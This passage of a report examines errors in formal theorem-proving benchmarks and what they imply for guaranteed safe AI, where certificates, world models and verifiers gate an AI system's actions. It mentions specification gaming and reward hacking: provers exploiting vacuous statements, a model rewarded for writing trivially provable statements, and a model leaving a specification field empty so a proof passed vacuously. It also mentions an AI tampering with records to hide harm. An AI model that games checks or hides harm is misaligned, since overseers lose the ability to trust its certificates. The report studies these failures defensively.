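
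Sometimes the error is already in the source text. A problem in ProverBench, the benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover, gives a general solution of the equation *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* in terms of *x* and *u* = *y* − 2*x*. Substitution turns the equation into *u*² − 3*x*² = 1, whose solutions satisfy *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source swaps *x* and *u*, so even a perfect translation would have been false.

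### How common the errors are

In an audit that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other developers have corrected, translated or repackaged some of these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total. It produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate.

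Most of the other findings are warnings, and many of the statements they flag may be fine. For example, when a statement subtracts one natural number from another, the software reports a finding if it fails to prove that the result cannot fall below zero. Possible divisions by zero account for 1,518 findings and subtractions for 796.

The total number of findings is a poor guide to whether a benchmark has improved. The November 2023 version of one miniF2F variant had 79 findings, 13 of them certified. A later version, with corrections to the statements, had 135 findings, but only six were certified.

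The totals also count some problems several times. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of these contain the same formal statements, split differently into training and test problems. Each has 74 findings, and the audit adds both to the total. Likewise, FormalMath appears both in full and as a subset of 425 problems.

A certified finding does not always mean that a theorem is false or vacuous. Half of the certified findings, 199 of 398, are axioms in ProverBench. Axioms don't belong in a benchmark file, but they may well be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example that −*a*/(1 + *a*) is greater than −1 whenever *a* is greater than −1, which is correct. A prover could use this axiom without proving it, but the axiom would not make any false theorem provable.

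FormalMath alone gives a clearer figure because it is the largest benchmark and has no axiom findings. The audit certified 141 findings in FormalMath's 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per 100. Of these, 55 are counterexamples showing that a theorem is false. Most of the other 86 are presumably vacuous theorems.

The true error rate is probably higher, because such certificates cover only errors that are visible in the formal statement alone. The Lean version of the exercise about groups of order 312 is true and its assumptions are consistent, so someone can find its error only by comparing it with the original exercise.

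Careful work by experts reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal. After people had formalized and reviewed all 50 statements by hand, the project used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to search for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations, which the project corrected before releasing the dataset. Another seven theorems were false as published because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

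The same work reports that Formal Conjectures, a collection of conjectures in Lean, contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026 and had received 511 corrections of misformalizations. These figures show that a large public collection needs continual repair, but they don't give an error rate, because one correction can cover several statements and one statement can need several corrections. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) says that benchmark errors took four years to come to light, and suggests that few people had paid attention to whether the theorems were correct. Writing out a full proof would have exposed many of the false ones, but the field gives little credit for that work, according to the same paper.

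### What the errors do to scores

To test the effect of false statements, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified errors from four datasets, corrected the statements by hand and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the original versions, which were unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

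This confirms that unprovable statements can make a prover's score understate its ability. Twenty problems selected for their errors cannot show how much correcting a whole benchmark would change the score, but a rough calculation suggests the change would be small. If 1% of a benchmark's statements are unprovable, about the share of counterexamples in FormalMath, and a prover would solve 15% of them after correction, its score would rise by 0.15 percentage points.

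Weakened statements have the opposite effect. ProofNet#, a human-corrected version of ProofNet, fixes some of them, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the provers they tested had lower pass rates on it than on the original, though they don't say how much lower. The same number of errors could change the score more here than with unprovable statements. Suppose 1% of the statements are wrongly easy, and the prover solves 90% of them before correction and 15% afterwards. Correcting them then lowers the score by 0.75 percentage points, five times the change in the previous example.

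The two effects can partly cancel, so a score that barely moves after a round of corrections does not show that the benchmark had few errors.

### Why accepted proofs favour easy errors

In training, these errors affect which proofs the model learns from. Suppose a share *m* of the training statements is wrongly easy, and the prover finds an accepted proof for a share *e* of them. For the remaining statements, its success rate is *p*. Out of *T* statements, the prover then solves *Tme* wrongly easy ones and *T*(1 − *m*)*p* others. The wrongly easy share of the accepted proofs is therefore

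$$\frac{me}{me+(1-m)p}.$$

The table shows what this means for 10,000 statements if 3% are wrongly easy and the prover solves 90% of those. All the figures are illustrative.

| Success rate on the other statements (*p*) | Wrongly easy statements solved | Other statements solved | Wrongly easy share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 270 | 4,850 | 5% |
| 10% | 270 | 970 | 22% |
| 1% | 270 | 97 | 74% |

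The statements are equally good in all three rows, and only the difficulty of the other problems changes. The ratio of wrongly easy statements to others is *m*/(1 − *m*) in the training set. Among the accepted proofs, the ratio is *e*/*p* times as large, which is a factor of 90 at *p* = 1%.

In this calculation, statements that an error has made unprovable count among the others. The prover never solves them, so they lower *p* and never appear among the accepted proofs. The checker therefore filters out errors that make a theorem unprovable but not those that make it easy. Someone who examines the accepted proofs for translation errors will see none of the false statements and may overestimate the quality of the translation.

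DeepSeek's PutnamBench score is a small real example of misformalized problems being concentrated among those a prover solves. The benchmark's maintainer removed two problems from the score because errors had made them easier. Those two are 0.3% of the benchmark's 658 problems but 4% of the 49 that the prover solved. The real concentration may be weaker, because the unsolved problems may include others that errors made easier.

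The influence of these proofs on the model depends on the training method. Expert iteration trains on all of them. In the reinforcement learning scheme that compares 32 attempts at each statement, a theorem has no influence if every attempt succeeds, because each proof's reward equals the average. The most influential errors are those the prover exploits only occasionally. A theorem that becomes trivial once the prover tries 0 as the period could well contain such an error.

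The share of wrongly easy statements can also grow during training if developers train the model that writes the statements too. If they reward it whenever a statement compiles, it can get the reward by writing vacuous statements. Rewarding it when the prover succeeds would be worse, because easier statements would be rewarded more often.

### Erdős Problem 124

For open problems, *p* is close to zero. If *p* were 0.1% in the example above, 97% of the accepted proofs would be of statements that misformalization had made easy.

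The solution of one open problem raised this concern in November 2025. Boris Alexeev had applied Aristotle, a prover developed by Harmonic, to Problem 124 on the Erdős Problems website, which collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns which whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of certain bases. Aristotle found a proof by itself and wrote it in Lean. In the Zulip thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

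Thomas Bloom, who had written up the problem for the website, then explained that Erdős had published two versions. The harder one comes from a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li. The easier one appeared the following year in two problem collections that Erdős wrote alone. Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version, but its proof appeared irrelevant to the harder one. Bloom compared the easier version to a competition problem in difficulty and doubted anyone had seriously worked on it.

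Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation of the difference. Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and without it the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a given sequence. Nobody had noticed this before Aristotle, which found the solution in hours.

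Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe Problem 124 as a misformalization that went undetected until an AI system found a trivial proof. But according to Bloom, in the thread that Nguyễn started, the Lean statement matched a question that Erdős had published, so any mistake was one Erdős made when he wrote the problem down in 1997.

Even that is uncertain. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but he called this pure speculation. He also noted, as weak evidence against it, that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution. Its authors may have overlooked that solution, in which case Erdős may have meant the easier question as he wrote it.

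So anyone who carefully compared the Lean code with the 1997 text would have found that they agreed. People noticed the gap because the proof was surprisingly short and because they could see from the 1996 paper what else Erdős might have meant. Without that earlier version, they would have had much less reason to think that the theorem fell short of his intention.

Problem 728 took a similar course at first. Its original wording was vague, and the first AI proof settled only one reading of it. Kevin Barreto later solved the intended version with Aristotle and GPT-5.2 Pro, but someone first had to decide which reading Erdős had intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes this as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

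Buzzard also wanted to know whether Problem 124 already had a solution in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, likewise points out that a proof assistant's acceptance does not show that a result is new.

### Unfaithful statements as training data

An unfaithful statement may still be good for training. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, with several different translations of each problem. They argue in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that every statement is useful for training "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem", because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it.

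Many of the statements probably mistranslated the original problems. When Lean experts judged the final translation system on 50 IMO problems, they found that it had translated 60% correctly on its first attempt. The figure was 81% for algebra but only 33% for combinatorics. If 40% of the training statements were also wrong, that would be 32 million. The real number could be quite different, because the training problems were not all of this kind and the developers improved the translation system during the project.

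The argument works because AlphaProof learns which proof step to take in a given situation. A valid step remains valid even when the theorem is not what the problem's author intended. For example, a proof that 1 is a suitable choice of *p* in the exercise about groups of order 312 is correct reasoning about groups, though not very instructive.

AlphaProof also uses false statements, which a system that trains only on proofs would discard. The training software randomly assigns the prover to prove or disprove each statement, and successful disproofs become training data too. The software does not return to a statement once the prover has disproved it, and it gives lower priority to statements that the prover has solved many times in a row. So the prover should spend little time on statements that a translation error has made trivial.

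During this training, AlphaProof solved a growing share of hand-formalized problems that it had not trained on. With about two minutes of computation per problem on one of Google's specialized chips, the final version solved 33% of a set of past IMO problems. This shows that a prover can become very strong despite training on many unfaithful statements. But because faithful and unfaithful statements were mixed together in training, we can't tell how much the unfaithful ones contributed to the improvement.

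Hubert and colleagues were much stricter when a statement had to represent a particular problem. For the 2024 IMO, experts formalized the five non-geometry problems by hand, and AlphaProof proved three of them. A valid proof of a mistranslated problem might have been useful in training, but it would have been worthless as a competition answer. The developers also evaluated AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F. When they trained the translation system on its own output, they kept only translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to an expert's statement.

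An unfaithful formal statement does harm when someone relies on it to express what they meant, as with a benchmark problem, an open conjecture or a safety specification. Training may add to the harm, because a prover that has practised on many vacuous theorems may have learned to look first for contradictions among the assumptions. This is a legitimate method of proof, but it is also the fastest way to obtain a certificate from a specification whose assumptions cannot all be true.

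## What guaranteed safe AI requires of a specification

In guaranteed safe AI, an AI system may act only if it has a formal certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues presented this in 2024 as the common core of several existing research programmes. They contrasted it with ordinary safety testing, which can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

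Their formal definition describes the AI system as a policy, $\pi$, which maps everything the system has observed and done so far to probabilities over its next action. The world model, $m$, takes the current state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It can return a set because nobody may know the right probabilities, for instance those of what a person will do. The specification is a function $\phi(\pi,m)$ with values between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or bounds that value. The system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies in a permissible range, $R$:

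$$V_\phi(\pi,m)\subseteq R.$$

Suppose $\phi$ is the probability that the system causes a fatal accident within a year, and society tolerates a probability of one in a million. Then $R$ is the interval from 0 to one in a million, and it is enough to prove that the probability is at most one in ten million.

### One decision, from proposal to release

Self-driving cars are one of the paper's examples. Suppose a car's driving system, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, wants to turn across the oncoming lane. The decision could go through these steps:

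1. The driving system proposes the turn, which will keep the car in the oncoming lane for 4 seconds.
2. The world model describes the situation. The nearest oncoming car is 100 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, and its driver may speed up by at most 3 metres per second every second.
3. The specification is that no other vehicle may reach the crossing point while the car is there.
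4. The driving system, or a separate prover, writes a certificate. Within 4 seconds the other car can travel at most 15 × 4 + ½ × 3 × 4² = 84 metres, which is less than 100.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and releases the action. If the other car were only 80 metres away, this argument would fail, and the car would have to wait.

The certificate is correct, but only relative to the world model. A driver who accelerates twice as hard as the model allows can cover 108 metres and hit the turning car. The specification has a gap too. It mentions only vehicles, so the same certificate would let the car turn and hit a pedestrian crossing the side road.

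Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs, to catch errors in the world model. If the oncoming driver accelerates too hard, the monitor should detect that the model no longer fits. Switching off the controller in the middle of a turn would be dangerous, so the car also needs a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to safety.

They also show how uncertainty about the world model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

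$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the probability of no errors is about 90% after 1,000 steps but 37% after 10,000. This is one reason to certify a system for a limited period and then require a new certificate.

### What people have to write down

Engineers routinely write safety specifications for controllers, such as a requirement that a drone stay inside a certain region. Specifications become harder to write as systems can do more things. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model has to include those facts. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then verification requires a reliable way to determine what the chatbot believes.

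An appendix to the paper sketches a definition of harm. It assigns every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient at 0.6, while another would have achieved 0.9. The first treatment caused harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. Someone therefore has to choose the utilities, and a default for every kind of situation, before a verifier can check for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that it would be challenging to use in a complex world model.

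It must also be possible to satisfy the specification completely. An instruction to make the world as good as possible does not qualify, because a system could always do more to follow it. And the specification has to remain accurate when a capable system searches for ways to meet it. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimizes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative specifications as one way to allow for such errors.

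Finally, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The framework leaves this to society, ideally through collective deliberation. A written specification helps because regulators and the public can read it and object.

### The levels, and how far current work reaches

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The ranks are not comparable across components, so two options with the same rank do not necessarily provide equal safety.

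| Level | Specification | World model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions | Trained black-box simulator | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Standardized tests |
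| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Randomized tests built from templates |
| 4 | Formal logic with learned definitions of human concepts | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | The same search, using the system's internal states |
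| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a bound on how much a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

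A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above, but the formal definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation.

Most current specifications, such as rules against collisions or access to certain files, are at level 3. Researchers are also trying to produce formal rules from ordinary language. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for the physical world, describes RoboGuard, in which a trusted language model translates safety rules for a robot into formal logic. A controller then reconciles the robot's plan, which may be malicious, with those rules. The review also cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but their accuracy remained an open question, as it does for machine-translated theorems.

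Engineers can write world models by hand for restricted settings, as they do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 4 or 5, which seems generous unless the model is derived from physics or the specification is independent of the model. Learned models that a verifier can analyse are less mature. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents them as a vision supported by partial results, such as models with measurable abstraction error. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes world models with formal guarantees as hard to build.

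Verifiers are the most advanced component. A machine-checked proof about software already reaches level 9, relative to the model of that software. A single system can mix levels, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it loosely. But current proofs check software against narrow specifications, and a level 9 proof of a level 3 specification does not rule out harms that the specification omits.

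### Why nobody has to trust the proof-writer

The central promise of guaranteed safe AI is that people can use a certificate without trusting the AI that wrote it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the exact condition for engineering work. Let $i$ be a request, $o$ the AI's output and $\hat S$ the formal requirement that people have approved. The verifier is sound if

$$V(i,o)=\text{accept}\;\Rightarrow\;\hat S(i,o).$$

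This condition does not depend on how the AI produced the output. A sound verifier will reject every bad output, even if a careless or hostile AI submits a thousand of them. Soundness makes $e$ zero in the earlier formula for the probability that an accepted proof is valid, $v/(v+e)$, so that probability is 1 for any prover that succeeds, however rarely.

A sound verifier can reject some good outputs. As long as there is a safe fallback, these mistaken refusals waste time and make the system less useful, but they don't make it less safe. The losses can be considerable, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes evidence from software agents that blocking unsafe actions can also stop an agent from finishing its task.

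The promise is attractive because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people need to understand only the checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long, and not the AI system or even the proof. They therefore consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs.

In an interview with ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple also argued that a trusted kernel gives feedback that is much harder to "reward hack" than ordinary software tests. A program can pass a set of tests by handling only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case in the formal statement, though not cases the statement leaves out.

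People still have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, so the promise is weaker if the same AI also writes those. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help propose and criticize specifications and find cases where two candidates differ. They also outline a way to train a prover together with a model that translates informal statements into formal ones. A translation counts as correct and becomes training data if the prover can prove it and it helps prove other statements the way the informal original does. The second condition counters the incentive, described earlier, to write statements that are easy to prove. It would catch many vacuous statements but could miss one that is useful yet weaker than the original.

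### Hardware that runs only proven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most ambitious use of such certificates. An AI would write proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Computer chips, drones and laboratory machines would run only code with a suitable proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs generally won't be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead discover useful algorithms, which other tools would turn into ordinary code.

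They illustrate the idea with a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. Proof requirements could stop the group at several points, because the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a certificate. But each certificate needs its own specification, such as a formal description of dangerous sequences for the synthesizer and of dangerous flights for the drones.

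Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of specifications, with AI helping to make sure they are complete. They would start with problems they consider well specified and leave requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. One of their examples is the requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, which they say is quite easy to formalize. But that wording would still allow access to a thief with a stolen password.

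### Harm as something to infer

A different approach avoids a hand-written safety rule. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. Harm, $H$, is simply 1 or 0. The system weighs the theories by how well they explain the data, $D$, and for an action in context, $x$, it picks a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic:

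$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D).$$

It then uses this theory's harm probability as a bound and blocks the action if the bound is too high. Here is an invented example with three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.05 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the bound is 20%, which is more cautious than the 9.6% average over all three theories. But if theory C is true, the real danger is 90% and the bound fails.

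Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures eventually stop if the observations are independent samples from the true theory and the system gave that theory a nonzero probability at the start. As data accumulate, the true theory becomes dominant, and the bound is then at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for observations that depend on one another, but these hold only with some probability.

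This method still needs information about what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave building a process to supply it to future work. They assume that someone has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the system stays uncertain about how to interpret it. Their setting also allows for an AI that tampers with the record so that the data show no harm when harm has occurred. The specification gap can therefore reappear in the data even if nobody has written a faulty formula.

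### ARIA's change of direction

The largest attempt described here to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to an ARIA funding call, the original aim was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for applications.

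ARIA then cancelled the planned £18 million machine-learning part of the programme in late 2025. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI was improving faster than he had expected, so a dedicated team no longer seemed worth funding. He later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised programme plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification, and writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely.

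The programme, due to end in 2027, now aims to help large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has chosen eight projects to receive £22 million, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, although existing projects may finish.

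The new projects can use much narrower specifications than a gatekeeper for general-purpose AI would need. In its call for proposals, ARIA asks for proofs of key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack the verified systems. ARIA attributes the change to these projects to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so it is not evidence that broader specifications turned out to be impossible.

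The longer-term plan is still broad. Ammann wants specifications to express, for example, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. She expects that, as AI does more of the proof work, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and audit specifications, including tools that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also lists as an open question how much the programme can gain from AI without relying on the AI's alignment.

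Published results so far mainly lay foundations for such work. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, both funded by ARIA, on combining mathematical certificates of stability for the parts of a larger system. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply processes. Neither has produced a safety certificate for a deployed AI system.

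### Proofs about the software around an agent

A narrower proposal already comes close to fulfilling the promise about untrusted AI. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the software through which an agent acts, not the AI model itself. The paper tests this approach on PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents from language models. PocketFlow passes the model's chosen actions, such as reading a file or using a tool, to the outside world.

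Their proof treats the model as a source of completely arbitrary actions. If $a_i$ is the action at step $i$, $s_i$ the state of the software before it and $e_i$ the resulting external event, the safety policy $\Pi$ must hold at every step:

$$\Pi(s_i,a_i,e_i,s_{i+1})\quad\text{for every sequence of actions }a_0,a_1,a_2,\ldots$$

The policy for PocketFlow lets the agent read only files inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Moon and Varshney first prove that an abstract model of the software obeys the policy. They then prove that every step of a more detailed model corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract one. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks both proofs and compiles the verified program to Python.

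No action the AI chooses can make the verified software read a file outside the workspace, however intelligent the AI is and whatever it intends. This avoids most of the difficulty with world models, because the policy covers only events at the software's boundary, not their later consequences.

The proof does not cover those consequences. An agent that may use an email tool could send a fraudulent message with it, and the policy would still hold. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, which depend on the meaning of what the AI writes. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through its tools, and it does not cover faults in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware. It adds little protection to a framework that lets the agent run any command, because almost every action is then permitted.

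Moon and Varshney used language models to write much of the formal specification and proof. They had a model write the safety properties without seeing the implementation, so that the specification wouldn't merely describe what the software already does. Three automatic tests then checked that the Dafny code was well formed, that removing most of the proof's content made verification fail, and that introducing a plausible modelling error also made it fail.

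In the runs used for comparison, the model could see the implementation. One agent's important actions did not fit the template for safety properties, and the model left a field in the specification empty. The safety rule covered only entries in that field, so it was vacuously true, just as "every item on this list is safe" is true of a blank list. Dafny accepted the proof and all three tests passed, although nothing checked the actions the rule should have covered.

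## Which prover failures carry over to a safety certificate

A safety certificate has much the same parts as a machine-checked theorem. The table matches them for an example controller that must keep a heated tank from exceeding 80°C.

| Theorem proving | Guaranteed safe AI | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion of the theorem | Specification | The temperature never exceeds 80°C |
| Assumptions | World model | How fast the tank heats and cools |
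| Proof | Certificate | Argument that the controller always switches the heater off in time |
| Kernel and the software around it | Verifier | Program that checks the argument |
| Training reward | Release decision | Permission to run the controller on the real tank |

The last row is the loosest match, because a reward changes the model that earns it, while a release decision only changes what a system is allowed to do. But the two can coincide, since Dalrymple and colleagues propose training the prover on its own successful proofs.

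The tank has a real counterpart in *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022), which uses the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove that a controller keeps a chemical reactor at or below its maximum safe temperature. The controller predicts how much the reactor could heat up before the next check, and stops the reaction if the temperature might pass the limit.

The tank example works the same way, and its numbers are invented. The tank's temperature rises by at most 0.5°C per second while the heater is on and does not rise while the heater is off. Every 10 seconds, the controller reads the temperature and leaves the heater on only if the reading is 75°C or less.

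The certificate starts from a tank at or below 80°C. If a reading is 75°C or less, the tank can gain at most 0.5 × 10 = 5°C before the next check. If the reading is higher, the heater is off and the temperature does not rise. Either way, the tank stays at or below 80°C through the next check, and the same argument applies again.

This argument depends on the accuracy of the heating rate in the world model. Bohrer says the proof for the simplest controlled reactor rests on idealistic assumptions, such as temperature having little effect on the reaction's speed. When Bohrer let the reaction speed up with temperature, the controller needed a more complicated prediction.

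### Four faulty certificates

Suppose the world model also includes a minimum heating rate of 0.2°C per second while the heater is on. Its author then adds that the tank loses at least 0.1°C per second to the surrounding air, but forgets to restrict this to times when the heater is off. With the heater on, the temperature would have to rise and fall at the same time, so the model allows no future in which the heater stays on. A controller that never switches the heater off therefore gets a valid certificate, but the certificate proves nothing about a real tank.

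Bohrer's model contains a harmless gap of this kind. Once a reactant runs out, the equations would make its amount negative, which the model does not allow, so time cannot pass in the model while the reaction is switched on. The proof does not cover that period, but the reaction releases no heat without its reactants.

A world model can also be free of contradictions but make assumptions that are too favorable to the controller. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) studies a self-driving car that must stop before any obstacle. No controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car, so the model has to assume that obstacles leave enough room to brake. If the model applies this assumption again at every step, the obstacle in effect moves away whenever the car fails to brake, and a controller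 that never brakes can be proved safe. The corresponding mistake for the tank would be to assume, at every check, that the incoming liquid is cool enough to give the controller time to react.

A test for contradictory assumptions would not catch this error. Selvaraj and colleagues instead prove that, under certain conditions on how the assumptions relate to the loop invariant (the property that the proof shows each step preserves), neither an overly favorable environment nor overly restrictive assumptions can make a faulty controller pass.

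Engineers made such errors long before anyone trained AI systems on proofs. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes researchers at IBM who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

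A weakened specification leaves more of the certificate intact, because the proof still correctly establishes what the specification says. If the specification limits the average temperature over each hour to 80°C, the controller can hold the tank at 100°C for half an hour and at 60°C for the other half. The proven limit on the average may be enough to predict the energy bill, but it doesn't protect a tank that bursts at 95°C.

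Default values can make a world model wrong outside the range its data covers. Suppose the model takes the heating rate from a table for fill levels between 20% and 100%, and the lookup returns 0 for any other level, much as Lean's natural-number subtraction returns 0 when the true answer is negative. A nearly empty tank heats fastest, but in the model it does not heat at all. A controller that always leaves the heater on below 20% will therefore pass verification. The certificate still proves that the temperature stays within the limit as long as the fill level stays within the table's range.

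In all of these cases, the certificate is a valid proof. A checker loophole, by contrast, can make the proof worthless even when the specification and the world model are flawless. If the verifier reports success when the theorem is missing from the file, as DeepSeek's software did, the certificate doesn't show that the controller is safe, though it may be.

### A bound on the risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that a safety argument is wrong. If $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

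$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{harm}\mid A)\,P(A)+P(\text{harm}\mid\neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

Neither $P(A)$ nor $P(\text{harm}\mid\neg A)$ can exceed 1, so

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{harm}\mid A)+P(\neg A).$$

The argument behind an accepted certificate can be unsound in three ways, with these probabilities:

- $\delta_{\text{check}}$ is the probability that the verifier has accepted an invalid certificate.
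- $\delta_{\text{model}}$ is the probability that the world model is wrong, so that the real tank can behave in ways the model excludes.
- $\delta_{\text{spec}}$ is the probability that the specification is inadequate, so that harm can occur even when the system meets it.

The probability of at least one of these faults is at most the sum of the three, whether or not they are independent. If there is no fault, harm requires a violation of the specification, and the certificate limits the probability of a violation to $\varepsilon$. It follows that

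$$P(\text{harm})\le\delta_{\text{check}}+\delta_{\text{model}}+\delta_{\text{spec}}+\varepsilon.$$

Safety engineers add up doubts in the same way. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for arguing that a system is safe, treats the doubt about a claim as at most the sum of the doubts about its supporting claims, and describes this bound as sound but often highly conservative. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the method to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, and each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%.

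With invented values of 10⁻⁴ for the checker, 10⁻² for the world model, 5 × 10⁻² for the specification and 10⁻⁶ for $\varepsilon$, the total is 0.0601. Making the checker a hundred times more reliable lowers the total only to 0.0600, while halving the doubt about the specification lowers it to 0.0351.

So even a large improvement to a small term barely changes the bound. Quoting $\varepsilon$, one in a million, as the risk of harm would also be misleading. But the numbers are invented, so they are not evidence that specifications are the weakest part of real certificates.

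The bound treats every fault as if it always led to harm, so it can understate how much a better checker would reduce actual harm. Suppose that only 1% of errors in the specification and the world model lead to harm, but every checker failure does, perhaps because the system exploits it. The three terms are then 0.0005 for the specification and 0.0001 each for the world model and the checker, about 0.0007 in total. A checker a hundred times more reliable would reduce the risk by 14%.

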